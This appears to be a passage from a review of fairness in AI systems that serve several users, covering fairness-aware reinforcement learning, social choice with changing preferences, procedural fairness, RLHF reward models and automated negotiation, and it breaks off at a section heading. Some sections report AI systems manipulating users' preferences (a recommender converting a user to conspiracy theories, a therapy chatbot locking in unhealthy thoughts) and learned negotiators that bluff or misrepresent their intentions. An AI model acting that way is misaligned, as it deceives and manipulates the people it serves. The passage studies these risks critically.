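The plans count as equal only when they are assessed at the end. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

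Scoring each moment separately doesn't account for who was worse off earlier. Suppose a robot does two chores a week, both for Ana in the first week and both for Ben in the second. If the designer takes each week's minimum, this plan scores zero in both weeks, just like a plan that does all the chores for Ana. Alamdari and colleagues suggest another score, which compares each user with the average at each moment and adds up the differences over time. Under the first plan, Ana is 1 above the average and then 1 below it, so her total is 0, and so is Ben's. Under the second plan, Ana's total is +2 and Ben's is −2. The unfairness is the sum of the squared totals, which is 0 for the first plan and 8 for the second.

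Sometimes fairness is possible only over time. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies the same scheme to AI systems that serve people with different values, and suggests turn-taking and queuing as models. For example, Ana and Ben cannot both choose tonight's dinner time, but they can each choose it on half the evenings.

### Memory and the FairQCM algorithm

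Fairness of this kind is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on more than the current state. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the state contains everything relevant. Alamdari and colleagues satisfy this assumption by adding a memory *m* to the state and a rule that updates it after each step. For example, when the robot serves Ana, the rule adds 1 to her total.

They prove that a finite memory can do this without approximation if and only if the users' status can take finitely many values and a finite-state machine can work out the current value from the history. A total that can grow forever does not meet this condition. In a run of limited length, however, the agent can store the totals.

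The memory slows learning, because the agent must learn what to do for every combination of state and memory. FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories) addresses this by learning from several possible memories at each step. It builds on Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from taking each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. Suppose a server gives a doughnut to a customer who already has three. Whether the customer is at the counter doesn't depend on the record of past doughnuts, so the algorithm can also calculate what the reward would have been if the customer had already had four or five, and learn from those imagined cases.

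Alamdari and colleagues prove that the basic version of FairQCM eventually finds the best policy if it tries every action often enough in every combination of state and memory and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. The agent must choose the imagined memories before it sees the result of its action. Otherwise it might, for example, imagine extra cases only after winning a lottery and overestimate the chance of winning.

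In the main test, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps and must give it to one of five customers. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The reward at each step is the sum of log(doughnuts so far + 1) over the customers, or zero if the doughnut is wasted. Giving each customer 20 doughnuts scores 15.2, while giving all 100 to one customer scores 4.6.

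Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, FairQCM achieved higher accumulated Nash welfare than learners that stored every total, stored only each customer's lead over the worst-off, or reset the totals whenever they were equal. It also achieved higher accumulated Nash welfare than a learner that used a recurrent neural network to form its own memory, although the recurrent network was quicker to learn not to waste doughnuts.

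FairQCM needs less experience but not necessarily less computation. It learned from up to 32 imagined cases per step and used batches of 2,048 cases for its updates, while the learner that stored every total used batches of 64. The extra computation is worthwhile when real experience is hard to collect. In the doughnut shop, though, a programmer can write down the best policy, which is to take turns, and this policy served as a benchmark. Learning is more useful when nobody knows the best policy in advance.

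The second test simulated a bank with four loan applicants in two groups. At the start, members of one group had a 0.5 probability of repaying a loan and members of the other had 0.9. Repaying raised an applicant's probability by 0.1 and defaulting lowered it by 0.1, within limits of 0.2 and 0.9. The reward penalised any difference between the numbers of loans the two groups had received, and the bank had to make a profit of at least 10 per cent. Over 40 steps, FairQCM again had the best fairness score, and all the learners met the profit target.

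But a loan can also harm the applicant. If an applicant's probability of repaying has fallen to 0.4, another loan lowers it by a further 0.02 on average. A bank that equalises the number of loans could therefore improve its fairness score while making the weaker group's credit worse. The result depends on what the designer chooses to record. If the aim is equal influence, the designer could also record how often each user got to decide.

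### Forgetting the distant past

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) addresses the problem of memories that keep growing. If a user can receive up to 1 at each step, that user's total after 1,000 steps can be anything up to 1,000. Each additional user multiplies the number of possible combinations of totals. Storing averages instead does not solve the problem, because the agent needs the number of steps so far to update them.

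Their solution is to discount the past in the same way that reinforcement learning usually discounts the future. At each step, the agent multiplies user *i*'s old record by a factor γₚ below 1 and adds the new reward *u*:

Zᵢ(t) = γₚ Zᵢ(t − 1) + uᵢ(t)

If rewards never exceed 1, the record can never exceed 1 + γₚ + γₚ² + … = 1/(1 − γₚ), however long the agent runs. This limit is 10 when γₚ = 0.9 and 100 when γₚ = 0.99. The weight of a past benefit halves in about 7 steps when γₚ = 0.9 and in about 69 steps when γₚ = 0.99.

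Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten simulated users and two indivisible resources to hand out at each step. Two advantaged users always valued a resource at between 0.8 and 1, while the others valued it at a random number between 0 and 1, so an agent that considered only the current step would keep favouring those two. In the reward, improvements in either the minimum or the product of the users' records had a weight of 0.9, and the total value of the resources handed out had a weight of 0.1. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and repeated each setting ten times.

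An agent with a perfect memory learned to be fair in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents that discounted the past learned at every episode length, and a discount factor of γₚ = 0.99 worked well for both welfare functions, the product and the minimum. For the product, γₚ = 0.9 was enough. The minimum required a longer memory because the reward responded only to changes for the worst-off user.

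The result shows that full totals can make learning fail in practice, but not exactly why. A million training steps amount to 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, so the agent with the perfect memory might have recovered with more training. Discounting changed the reward as well as the memory, because the fairness term used the discounted records. The experiment also left out a simpler remedy that Alamdari and colleagues had tried. They stored only each user's lead over the worst-off user, which stays small as long as the agent is fair.

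Kumar and Yeoh give an example in which a discounted memory leaves an earlier inequality partly uncorrected. Alice has a resource to herself for ten steps, and then Bob joins. Suppose each step is worth 1 and the agent maximises the smaller of their two records. With a perfect memory, Bob gets everything for the next ten steps, until both have 10. With γₚ = 0.9, Alice's record is only 6.5 when Bob arrives and continues to shrink, so the agent starts sharing after five steps, and Alice's undiscounted total stays five ahead of Bob's.

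That seems reasonable if Bob wasn't there before, since Alice took nothing from him. But the records would be the same if Bob had been there all along and the agent had ignored him, so discounting treats both cases alike, even though in the second he has a claim to the other five. Kumar and Yeoh justify discounting partly by citing psychological research in which people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily, but they did not ask anyone to judge their agent. They accept that a full record suits areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding. A household agent may need only a short memory for dinner times, but it should probably keep a permanent record of large or deliberate inequalities.

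### When preferences change

All these agents serve users whose preferences don't change. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) models groups whose preferences change in response to the group's decisions. Its example is MoveOn, an online campaigning organisation with more than five million members at the time. When MoveOn takes up a cause, its members' priorities shift, which affects which cause it should choose next.

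In the model, the state is the full list of the members' rankings and an action is the choice of a cause. Each member's next ranking depends on the current ranking, the chosen cause and chance. A policy is a voting rule because it assigns a winner to every possible list of rankings. Designers can therefore look for the policy with the highest long-run reward among those that meet the usual standards for voting rules.

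The number of states grows quickly. Three causes can be ranked in six ways, so ten members can hold 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations of rankings. But if all members change their minds in the same way, only the number holding each ranking matters, which leaves 3,003 states. Parkes and Procaccia use such symmetries to find the best policies efficiently for large groups, provided there are few causes and few types of member. They assume the model of how preferences change is known, although a real organisation would have to estimate it.

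One of their standards is that the organisation should never choose a cause if every member currently prefers some other cause. Kulkarni and Neth (2020) disagree with this standard in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*. They use numerical utilities instead of rankings and consider an agent that maximises the discounted sum of everyone's utilities over time. This agent may reject what everyone wants now because another option leads to a better future.

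For example, suppose pizza tonight is worth 3 each to Ana and Ben, and a new vegetable dish is worth 2 each. If the robot cooks the new dish, they will develop a taste for it, and tomorrow's dinner will be worth 5 to each of them instead of 3. Over the two evenings, pizza gives a total of 6 + 6 = 12 and the new dish gives 4 + 10 = 14. Unless the robot discounts tomorrow by more than half, it cooks the new dish even though both of them prefer pizza tonight.

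Part of this disagreement depends on what the users' preferences cover. If Ana and Ben know that they will come to like the dish, they may prefer the two-day plan themselves, in which case the robot isn't overriding anyone. Kulkarni and Neth's utilities apply only to the current choice, so they exclude this possibility. Parkes and Procaccia's standard is safer when the robot's forecast is uncertain or the users would reject the plan even after hearing the forecast.

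Kulkarni and Neth also derive conditions under which the agent's reward at each step must rank the options by the sum of utilities. These conditions allow the reward to be the sum itself or, for instance, its square root, and the choice affects how the agent compares different days. Totals of 0 and 10 on two days score higher than totals of 4 and 4 if the agent adds up the sums (10 against 8), but lower if it adds up the square roots (about 3.2 against 4). A designer therefore has to decide separately how much a bad day matters.

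### Agents that shape preferences

An agent that can change what people want may make them easier to satisfy instead of serving them better. Ana and Ben's conflict over dinner would disappear if the robot persuaded Ana to stop caring about eating at six. Parkes and Procaccia's example rewards include one for choosing the designer's favourite cause and one for choosing a cause that a majority prefers to every other. Either could reward an organisation for steering its members' preferences.

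Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this problem for a single user in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he values each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the value Bob assigns at each step, its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning have a similar incentive, because their reward is usually the user's engagement at the time.

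As with the vegetable dish, the calculation involves an initial loss followed by larger gains. Most people would probably accept the new dish and object to the conspiracy theories, but nothing in the rewards distinguishes the two cases. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by keeping the mathematics of their example and changing the story around it, so that the influence can seem desirable.

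One reply is to judge everything by the user's initial preferences. The system then leaves Bob alone if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the theories, it keeps showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start and keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user would later have questioned. With several users, this would also lock in whatever balance existed between them at the start.

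Another reply is to make the agent plan over a shorter period. If it looks only one step ahead, converting Bob brings a loss and no gain. But this also removes the incentive for influence that users would welcome, such as getting Ana and Ben to try the new dish. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the period can create incentives for other kinds of influence, so it is only a partial solution.

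Parkes and Procaccia's standard also offers some protection, since it forbids anything that all users currently like less than an available alternative. If Bob were the only user, it would stop the system from converting him, but if he already believed the theories, it would require the system to keep showing them to him. With two users, one user's approval is enough to remove the protection. For example, if Ben would be happy to see Ana give up on dinner at six, their preferences are not unanimous and the robot may go ahead.

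Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose user's preferences can change. Each objective either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the agent can only do nothing. They still think acceptable assistants are possible, because people help one another without a complete theory of whether a person's earlier or later preferences count. This is a reasonable hope, but their analysis uses small constructed examples and does not show how often or how much real systems change preferences.

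The designer also has to decide how quickly an agent should adapt to a change in users' preferences. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that answers that reflect a population's range of views now may not do so later. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that updates slowly becomes out of date, while one that updates quickly may overreact to passing behaviour or manipulation. A shared agent's own decisions may also have caused the change. If Ana stops asking for dinner at six after a month of dinners at seven, she may have come to like the later time or may have given up. The robot cannot tell which from her silence, so it should ask her before it changes her recorded preference.

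## Simulations that compare a fair procedure with a fair result

Asking Ana before changing her recorded preference may not affect the dinner time, but it gives her a say in it. An agent that gives its users a say can be hard to tell from one that doesn't. Suppose dinner at six is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and dinner at seven is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben. One robot lets them take turns choosing, so it cooks at six one evening and at seven the next. Another follows the same timetable because Ana set it without asking Ben. With either robot, each owner has a return of 5 after ten evenings.

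No outcome assessment can distinguish the two robots, whatever welfare function it uses. Measuring fairness at intermediate times doesn't help, because the two robots' totals match after every evening. A process assessment can distinguish them, because it measures how much influence each user had. The difference would affect the returns only if something changed. For example, if Ben began to want dinner at eight, the first robot would cook at eight on his evenings, but the second would keep cooking at seven until Ana decided otherwise.

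### Equal influence in a bandit

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, turn equal influence into a standard that an agent can learn to meet. In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses one of *K* actions, called arms, and learns the rewards of each by trying it. The situation is the same in every round. In this paper's setting, each action rewards all *N* users at once, in different amounts. A policy chooses action *k* with probability pₖ, so user *i*'s expected reward per round is Σₖ pₖ μᵢₖ, where μᵢₖ is the average reward that *i* gets from action *k*.

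A policy is procedurally fair if one can divide its action probabilities among the *N* users so that each user has a share of 1/*N*, all of it on that user's favourite action. Users with several favourite actions may split their share among those actions. For the five housemates, this gives the same result as random dictatorship, so the robot cooks with probability 3/5 and cleans otherwise. Doubling one user's rewards or listing gardening as two separate actions does not change this result, although such changes affected the sum of returns and the volume-based ranks.

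Other policies get a score between 0 and 1. The score is the largest total probability that one can assign to users in this way without giving anyone more than 1/*N*. If the robot always cooked, the three housemates who like cooking best would get 1/5 each and the other two would get nothing, so the score would be 0.6.

Caiata and colleagues prove that this standard can conflict with standards for results. In their example, user 1 gets *M*, a number between 0 and 1, from action 1 and nothing from any other action. Everyone else gets 1 from action 2 and nothing otherwise. With two users and *M* = 0.5, equal influence means choosing each action half the time, which gives them average rewards of 0.25 and 0.5. To equalize their rewards, the agent would have to choose action 1 two-thirds of the time, giving each user an average of 1/3. To maximize the total reward, it would always choose action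 2, and user 1 would get nothing.

Adding a third action can increase the differences between the standards. Suppose cooking is worth 10 to Ana and 2 to Ben, gardening is worth 6 to Ana and 5 to Ben, and cleaning is worth 3 to each.

| Standard | What the robot does | Ana | Ben | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | Cooks half the time, gardens half the time | 8 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
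| Highest total | Always cooks | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Least inequality | Always cleans | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Both owners would rather have the robot garden all the time than clean. Minimizing inequality rules out gardening all the time because that leaves a difference of 1 between the two owners.

### Learning who likes what

The agent doesn't know the users' favourites at the start, so it tries every action once and then keeps a running average of each user's reward from each action, with a margin of error that shrinks with more data. An action remains a possible favourite for a user as long as the upper limit of its estimated reward is at least as high as the lower limit for the action that looks best. The agent divides each user's 1/*N* among that user's possible favourites. If several divisions are possible, it chooses the one that maximises the product of the users' decision shares, where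 a user's decision share is the total probability of that user's favourites. In round *t* it also picks an action at random with probability t^(γ − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1, so that it never stops learning about any action.

Regret here is the number of rounds in which the agent has the wrong set of favourites for at least one user, plus *K* for the first tries. Over *T* rounds, Caiata and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most proportional to

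K + T^γ/γ + [(1 + α)² γ K ln(NKT)/Δ²]^(1/γ)

Here α ≥ 1 sets the width of the margins, and Δ is the smallest gap between any user's favourite and an action that is not a favourite. The bound grows more slowly than *T*, so the share of rounds with a mistake approaches zero.

In a test with 50 users, four actions and γ = 0.7, the constants in the proof guarantee the right favourites only after several million rounds. The researchers ran the algorithm for 100,000 rounds and report that the policy converged. The bound also counts mistakes rather than lost reward. Halving Δ makes its last term about seven times larger when γ = 0.7, even though a user loses less reward when the algorithm confuses two actions that are closer in value.

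### What equal influence costs

To see how often the standards conflict, Caiata and colleagues generated 7,776 cases with two to ten users and two to ten actions. They used the true average rewards to calculate the best policy under each of six rules. They also took 50 real people's rankings of four options and assigned values of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1 to each person's first to fourth choices.

The table uses the influence score defined above. The equality score is 1 minus the average squared difference between two users' expected rewards, measured relative to the most equal policy. Welfare is the share of the highest possible total.

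| Rule | Influence, generated cases | Equality, same cases | Welfare, same cases | Influence, real rankings | Equality, same rankings | Welfare, same rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Least inequality | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Highest total | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Highest minimum | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
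| Highest product | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Generalised Gini | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Equal influence reduced total welfare by 3 per cent on average in the generated cases and by 10 per cent with the real rankings. When users had similar rankings, it led to almost the same policy as maximising the total. As disagreement grew, the influence scores of the other rules fell, except for least inequality. When everyone has the same favourite, least inequality may require rejecting it to keep the rewards equal.

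These losses are probably underestimates. The researchers drew every user's rewards from the same distribution, so no user systematically had more at stake than the others. Equal influence leads to the largest losses when one user has more at stake. The equality score also makes large differences look small because it squares them. If a perfectly equal policy exists, a score of 0.98 allows a typical difference of 0.14 between two users on a scale from 0 to 1.

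The influence score depends only on users' favourites. In the earlier example with three dinner times, a robot that always served dinner at half past six would have an influence score of 0, although Ana and Ben both prefer that time to a lottery between six and seven.

### Separate reward models for different raters

In RLHF, developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, argue that this lets the majority's preferences dominate. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time and produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

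The alternative, Preference-Aware RLHF, sorts raters into three clusters by the content and length of the answers they preferred, then fits a separate reward model to each cluster's comparisons. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers kept a quarter of the raters for testing and measured how often a reward model gave the higher score to the answer the rater preferred.

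| Raters, with the paper's labels | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Other "minority" group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The rise in overall accuracy is too large to be chance. It is also unsurprising, since one model cannot satisfy both people who want short answers and people who want long ones. All three groups had 20 raters, so the experiment doesn't show a majority outweighing minorities. The single model's overall accuracy was below the 50% expected from a coin toss. It had 768 inputs and only about 730 comparisons to learn from, which may explain part of its poor performance.

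The smaller gap is weak evidence of greater fairness. The test used about 240 comparisons, or roughly 80 per group if the test raters were spread evenly, so each group's accuracy is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Despite the paper's title, accuracy per group measures results. Gopinadh and colleagues also did not train a language model with the rewards.

Because the researchers chose the programmed raters' preferences, the simulation cannot show whether real people fall into three such groups. It also cannot show whether people would feel better represented by a separate model or would object to an algorithm assigning them to a cluster. Separate models help only if each group can have its own answers, so they would not help decide when Ana and Ben's robot should cook.

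### Evidence from people on having a say

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began studying such questions experimentally in the 1970s, using mock trials. *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of their book, describes one in which participants were accused of business espionage. The experimenters varied whether participants believed they were guilty, whether the verdict went against them, and whether the trial was adversarial, with opposing lawyers, or inquisitorial, with one person presenting the evidence. Participants and observers both favoured the adversarial trial. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo's (1997) summary of the research, people consider a procedure fairer if it lets them express their views and argue their case, even when the result is poor.

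Diamond and Zeisel doubted that students represented the general public. They also thought the experiments had exaggerated the contrast between the two systems, since European courts also have opposing lawyers. However, later research found similar effects outside the laboratory. *The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others* describes the psychologist Tom Tyler's survey of defendants in Chicago's traffic court. Judges often dismissed cases without a hearing, and many of the defendants in those cases left unhappy although they had won.

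Surveys cannot fully separate procedure from result, because people who like a decision may describe the procedure more kindly. *What is procedural justice?* found that seven considerations, including the quality of the decisions, independently affected whether citizens thought the authorities had acted fairly. Experiments avoid part of this problem by varying the procedure directly. In *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision makers* (2013), people who could state their opinion before a decision treated the decision-maker more kindly afterwards, whatever the decision was.

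A fair procedure matters most to people who lose. According to *High procedural fairness*, when people consider a procedure fair, their support for a decision depends less on whether it favours them. This is encouraging for designers of a shared agent, which will often have to disappoint someone. But *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* reports that people in legal proceedings care at least as much about the process as about the outcome "in most contexts but not all".

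Recent research on algorithms supports the same conclusion. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between two hypothetical hiring systems eight times. They varied six features of the systems independently at random, including how many qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected. The table shows how much each change in a feature raised the probability that a job seeker chose a system.

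| Change | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human then decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review their case | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
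| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The value applicants placed on human review changed by less than 5 percentage points, the limit the researchers had set in advance for a negligible change, as the error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent. This suggests that people value the right to a review partly for its own sake, because if they valued it only for correcting errors, they should value it more when errors are common. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, applicants may also have doubted that reviews work when a system makes many mistakes. The choices were hypothetical, and the reviews involved no delay or effort.

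None of these studies tests equal shares of influence among users. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) explain in *An integrative framework* that Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control (how much people can present their case before a decision) from decision control (their say in the decision itself). The trials and the voice experiment mainly concern process control, while the bandit algorithm gives users only decision control, with no way to present arguments or receive reasons. People may not need an equal share of influence. In a 2018 experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust it, even if the adjustments allowed were too small to improve its forecasts appreciably.

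Good evidence supports letting Ana and Ben state their case and challenge a decision, but much less evidence supports giving each of them exactly half the probability.

### When a fair procedure gives a bad result

One of the proofs by Caiata and colleagues contains an example that counts against equal influence. User 1 values two actions at 1 and 0.99, and user 2 values them at 0 and 1. Under equal influence, the agent chooses each action half the time, so user 1 expects 0.995 and user 2 expects 0.5. If the agent always chose the second action, user 1 would get only 0.005 less and user 2 would get twice as much. Most people would probably prefer that result, but the paper uses the example to criticise the product of returns, which selects the second action every time and leaves user 1 with no decision share.

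A defender of equal influence can reply that users often disagree about which results are good. In the example with three chores, the result with the highest total gives Ana her favourite and Ben his least favourite, while the least unequal result is one neither wants. A designer who picks one of these standards imposes it on both users. A participant in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), a study of recommendations on the lending platform Kiva, compared telling people what is fair to "playing God" and wanted tools that let lenders decide for themselves.

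This is a good reason not to rely on a welfare function alone, but equal influence also requires the designer to judge who counts as a user and which actions are available. Equal shares, like ranks, also ignore how much each user has at stake. A designer can rule out serious harms before dividing the influence, since users who disagree about chores may still agree that the robot should not injure anyone.

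The reply also fails when the users agree that another result would be better, as Ana and Ben do about half past six. A robot that insisted on the lottery would keep their influence equal against their wishes. Equal influence would work better as a fallback that the users can replace with anything they all prefer. In the example with values of 1 and 0.99, user 1 would still refuse to give up the 0.005 unless user 2 offered something in return, such as a larger say in another decision.

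## Simulated negotiations between agents that represent users

Ana and Ben could bargain over such an exchange themselves, or each could have a representative, a program that makes and accepts offers for its user. The robot then carries out whatever both representatives accept.

### The alternating-offers protocol

Two representatives usually follow the alternating-offers protocol, in which they take turns to propose a deal until one accepts the other's offer or the deadline passes. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the value of a deal reached in round *t* as

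U = δᵗ⁻¹ (w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ)

Here xᵢ is the party's share of issue *i*, wᵢ is the weight the party gives that issue, and δ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later deals worth less. If the deadline passes, both parties get 0.

Suppose Ana and Ben must decide who sets the dinner time and who chooses the robot's Saturday chores. They can divide either issue by taking turns. Ana gives dinner a weight of 0.8 and Saturdays 0.2, while Ben gives dinner 0.3 and Saturdays 0.7.

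| Deal | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trade: Ana sets every dinner, Ben chooses every Saturday | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ana sets every dinner, they share Saturdays | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| They share dinners, Ben chooses every Saturday | 0.4 | 0.85 |

The trade is better for both than sharing everything equally, but they can find it only if they negotiate the two issues together. If they settled each issue separately, any gain for Ana would be a loss for Ben, and they might well end up sharing both equally.

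Delay reduces the value of the trade. With δ = 0.9, it is worth 0.65 to Ana and 0.57 to Ben in the third round, and 0.52 and 0.46 in the fifth. By then, Ben would have done better to share everything equally in the first round.

The fallback determines what a representative should accept at the deadline. If Ben gets nothing without a deal, his representative should accept the third deal in the table in the last round, because 0.35 is better than 0. If the robot instead gives both owners equal influence when there is no deal, Ben gets 0.5 without a deal and his representative should refuse. With these fallbacks, the trade is also the Nash bargaining solution.

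The number of rounds also affects the split. Suppose two parties are dividing a single issue, know each other's values and plan ahead perfectly. With one round, the party who proposes can keep almost everything. With two rounds and δ = 0.9, the second party could take almost everything in the last round, which would be worth 0.9 in the first. The first party therefore has to offer 0.9 immediately and keeps only 0.1. With three rounds, the first party keeps about 0.91. In practice the parties rarely know each other's values, so they need a strategy for discovering what the other will accept.

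### What a negotiator learns

Reinforcement learning can find such a strategy through practice. The state is what the representative knows, including the time left, the offers so far, and its own user's preferences and fallback. The action is to accept the current offer, or to reject it and propose something else. The reward is usually the value of the final deal to the representative's own user.

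Early systems learned only parts of the negotiation strategy. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) used reinforcement learning only to set the lowest value that the negotiator should offer or accept at each moment. The reward was the estimated value of the deal if the two sides agreed, the estimated value of the opponent's latest offer if they were still negotiating, and −1 if the negotiation failed. An optimisation program chose in advance which tactics to use in each phase, and a statistical model estimated the opponent's preferences from the terms that appeared most often in its offers.

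The system also had to estimate its own user's preferences, because the user ranked only a few example deals. If Ana says she would rather set every dinner than choose every Saturday, her weight for dinner must be above 0.5. If she would rather set half the dinners than choose every Saturday, it must be above 2/3. The system searched for weights that reproduced the user's ranking as closely as possible.

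In simulated tournaments, this negotiator did better than winners of earlier competitions, both for its own user and in total welfare. But the opponents included three programs that Bagga and colleagues had used to tune the negotiator's tactics.

Chang trained one neural network to make offers and another to decide when to accept. The networks learned to exploit opponents that made concessions on a fixed timetable. Against opponents that reciprocated concessions, they learned to cooperate, sometimes by making threats that a rational negotiator would not carry out.

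Later systems needed less manual design. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) describes a negotiator whose single learned policy makes all decisions, including what to offer and when to accept. Its performance generalized to opponents and randomly generated scenarios that were not used in training. All these negotiations had only two parties, and each party's value for a deal was a weighted sum of its values for the separate issues.

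Renting also doubts the usual way of measuring progress, which is to enter a new negotiator in a tournament and compare average scores. Negotiator A may do better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so their ranking depends on which other negotiators take part. A new negotiator that beats the previous winners may simply be well suited to negotiating against them.

### When representatives care only about their own users

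A representative that is rewarded only for its own user's gain has a reason to hold out for more. Chang's opponents, which concede on a fixed timetable, show the drawback of holding out. In round *t* of *T*, such an opponent can insist on a deal worth at least 1 − (t/T)^(1/c) to itself before discounting. With *c* = 1 it lowers its demand steadily, and with *c* = 0.2 it concedes very little until near the deadline.

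Suppose Ana's and Ben's representatives have ten rounds and both use *c* = 1. They can agree on the trade in the third round, when both demand 0.7. If both use *c* = 0.2, no deal satisfies them until the eighth round. By then, discounting has reduced the value of the same trade to 0.38 for Ana and 0.33 for Ben, about 40 per cent less than in the third round.

If only Ana's representative is stubborn, the two representatives agree in the seventh round on a deal worth at least 0.83 to Ana and at most 0.59 to Ben, before discounting. If delay did not reduce the deal's value, Ana would therefore gain and Ben would lose, although their preferences had not changed. With δ = 0.9, Ana loses more from the delay than she gains from the better terms.

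Negotiations can also end without agreement, as about 11 per cent of the best-performing negotiator's did in one of Renting's tournaments. These failures reduced the welfare of the whole group. Renting expects programs to bargain more aggressively than people would be comfortable with, because programs are not sensitive to social norms. Programs may also deceive. Chang cites an earlier study in which negotiators trained with reinforcement learning to bargain in natural language misrepresented their intentions.

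One remedy is to give all the representatives the same reward, such as the sum of the users' returns. They would then have no reason to delay, and Ana's and Ben's representatives would choose the trade immediately. But the system would in effect be a single preference-aggregation agent divided among several programs. It would need a common scale for the users' returns, which bargaining otherwise avoids, and users could gain by exaggerating their preferences to their representatives.

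A shared reward works even less well if only some representatives have it. Suppose Ana's representative maximises the sum, Ben's maximises his own return, and both users have a fallback of 0.5. Ben's representative insists on the last deal in the table, worth 0.4 to Ana and 0.85 to Ben. Ana's representative accepts because the total of 1.25 is higher than the 1.0 they would get without a deal, but Ana gets less than her fallback. Renting warns of this kind of exploitation and knows of no clear way to avoid it. In a household, the designer can at least require every representative to refuse deals that are worse than its user's fallback.

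### Language models and people in the same game

Language models can negotiate without special training if a prompt explains the rules. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with people in a trading game for three players. The game used chips in two, three or four colours, and each player started with ten of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in total, and either of the other two players could accept.

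The researchers paid 216 people according to their gains. They then gave the same starting positions to groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, of Gemini 1.5 Pro, or of a Bayesian program written for the game. The program assigns probabilities to the other players' private values and rules out values that their decisions contradict. For example, if a player refuses to give up a blue chip for a green one, the program rules out values below $0.50 for that player's blue chip.

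| Players | Share of the highest possible total gain | Typical offers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 74–80% | Asked for more chips than they gave, often refused |
| People | 54–69% | About as many chips given as received |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Often gave more chips than they asked for, usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Often gave more chips than they asked for, usually accepted |

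People and GPT-4o gained about the same in total but bargained differently, which a comparison of their total gains alone would have missed. The language models often committed their chips too early. Qian and colleagues give the example of a player who traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left.

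A representative that gives away too much would be easy to exploit, but the researchers did not test this because they never mixed different kinds of player. The experiment also favoured the Bayesian program, since refused offers did no lasting damage in a short game between strangers. Both language models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would bargain.

### Digital representatives

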